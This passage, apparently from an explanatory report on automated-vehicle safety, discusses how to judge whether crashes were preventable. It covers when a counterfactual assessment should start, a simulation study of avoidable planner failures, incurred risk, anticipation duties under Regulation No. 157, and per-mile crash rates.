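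Low crash rates and few claims also don't show that the remaining crashes were unavoidable. The Waymo that hit a pole in Phoenix adds only one minor crash to the total, but it could have avoided the pole. If a speeding driver runs a red light and hits a Waymo, the other driver is responsible, but the Waymo might still have avoided the crash by responding faster. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists inattention, aggressive driving and speeding by other people among the dangers that the company wants its cars to compensate for, but a claims record can't show how well they do this.

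### When the clock starts

In the 10 m example, the fixed-delay model takes the automated car's speed as given. Had the car slowed to 14 m/s before the other car moved, the model driver would have needed only 6.7 m to stop closing on it. The collision therefore counts as unpreventable if judged from the moment the other car leaves its normal range, but not if judged from a few seconds earlier. Critics can fairly object that a late start excuses the driving that put the automated car in danger.

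The same choice affects tests in simulation. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) sorted simulated crashes by whether a modified planner could have avoided them. It rewound each crash by 2 seconds, a figure taken from research on human reaction times, then adjusted three planner settings, such as how wide an area the planner watched, up to 100 times. If that failed, a separate safety policy took over. At each step, this policy considered 30 random actions and chose the one with the lowest estimated chance of a collision, assuming random driving afterwards.

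| Scene, with varied traffic | Failures | Avoided by new settings | Avoided only by the safety policy | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |
| Right turn | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |

The results helped identify possible fixes. In one crash, the planner braked for a car that had stopped on a bend, then stopped detecting it and accelerated into it. Monitoring a wider area would have prevented this, though it might have caused problems elsewhere. But the "not avoided" column depends on the 2-second rewind limit. The simulated cars had a top speed of 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so a car at top speed needed the full 2 seconds to stop. Rewinding further would probably have moved some of these crashes into the other columns. The researchers kept the rewind short because a longer one could produce a completely different run in which the original danger never arose.

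That is a reasonable choice for finding faults in emergency responses. The problem with simply starting the assessment earlier is that, given enough time, almost any collision is preventable, if only by taking another road. Hindsight makes this worse. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly within its lane, as cars often do, and suddenly cuts in a second or two later. A model that brakes at the first drift avoids the collision, so it counts as preventable, even though a careful human would have had no reason to react to the drift.

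A better reply is to judge the earlier decision by the risk at the time, as incurred risk does by measuring how much safety each decision lost. Suppose one in 100,000 cars about to be overtaken cuts in so sharply that the overtaking car would hit it at 16 m/s but not at 14 m/s. Overtaking at the higher speed then adds 0.00001 to the risk of a collision. This is negligible for one overtaking, but a fleet that overtakes 10 million times would have 100 extra collisions. Regulators would have to decide whether preventing them justifies slower traffic. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns that a reference driver who is too careful would make automated cars less useful.

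Regulators can also treat anticipation as a separate duty. Regulation No. 157 requires systems to anticipate what other road users may do and to keep a minimum distance from the car ahead, whether or not a collision follows. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, argue that current testing focuses too much on avoiding collisions, and propose a framework for judging driving behaviour as a whole. With a separate duty to anticipate, starting the assessment of preventability late does less harm, because a car that approaches too fast fails the anticipation test even if its emergency braking is faultless.

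Crash rates per mile avoid the problem in another way. They count every mile from the start of the trip, so they would reveal a car that kept creating its own hard situations, like policy P in the earlier crossing example. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes at intersections is evidence against this pattern, because many of those crashes begin with another driver's mistake and good emergency braking alone would probably not have prevented 96% of them.
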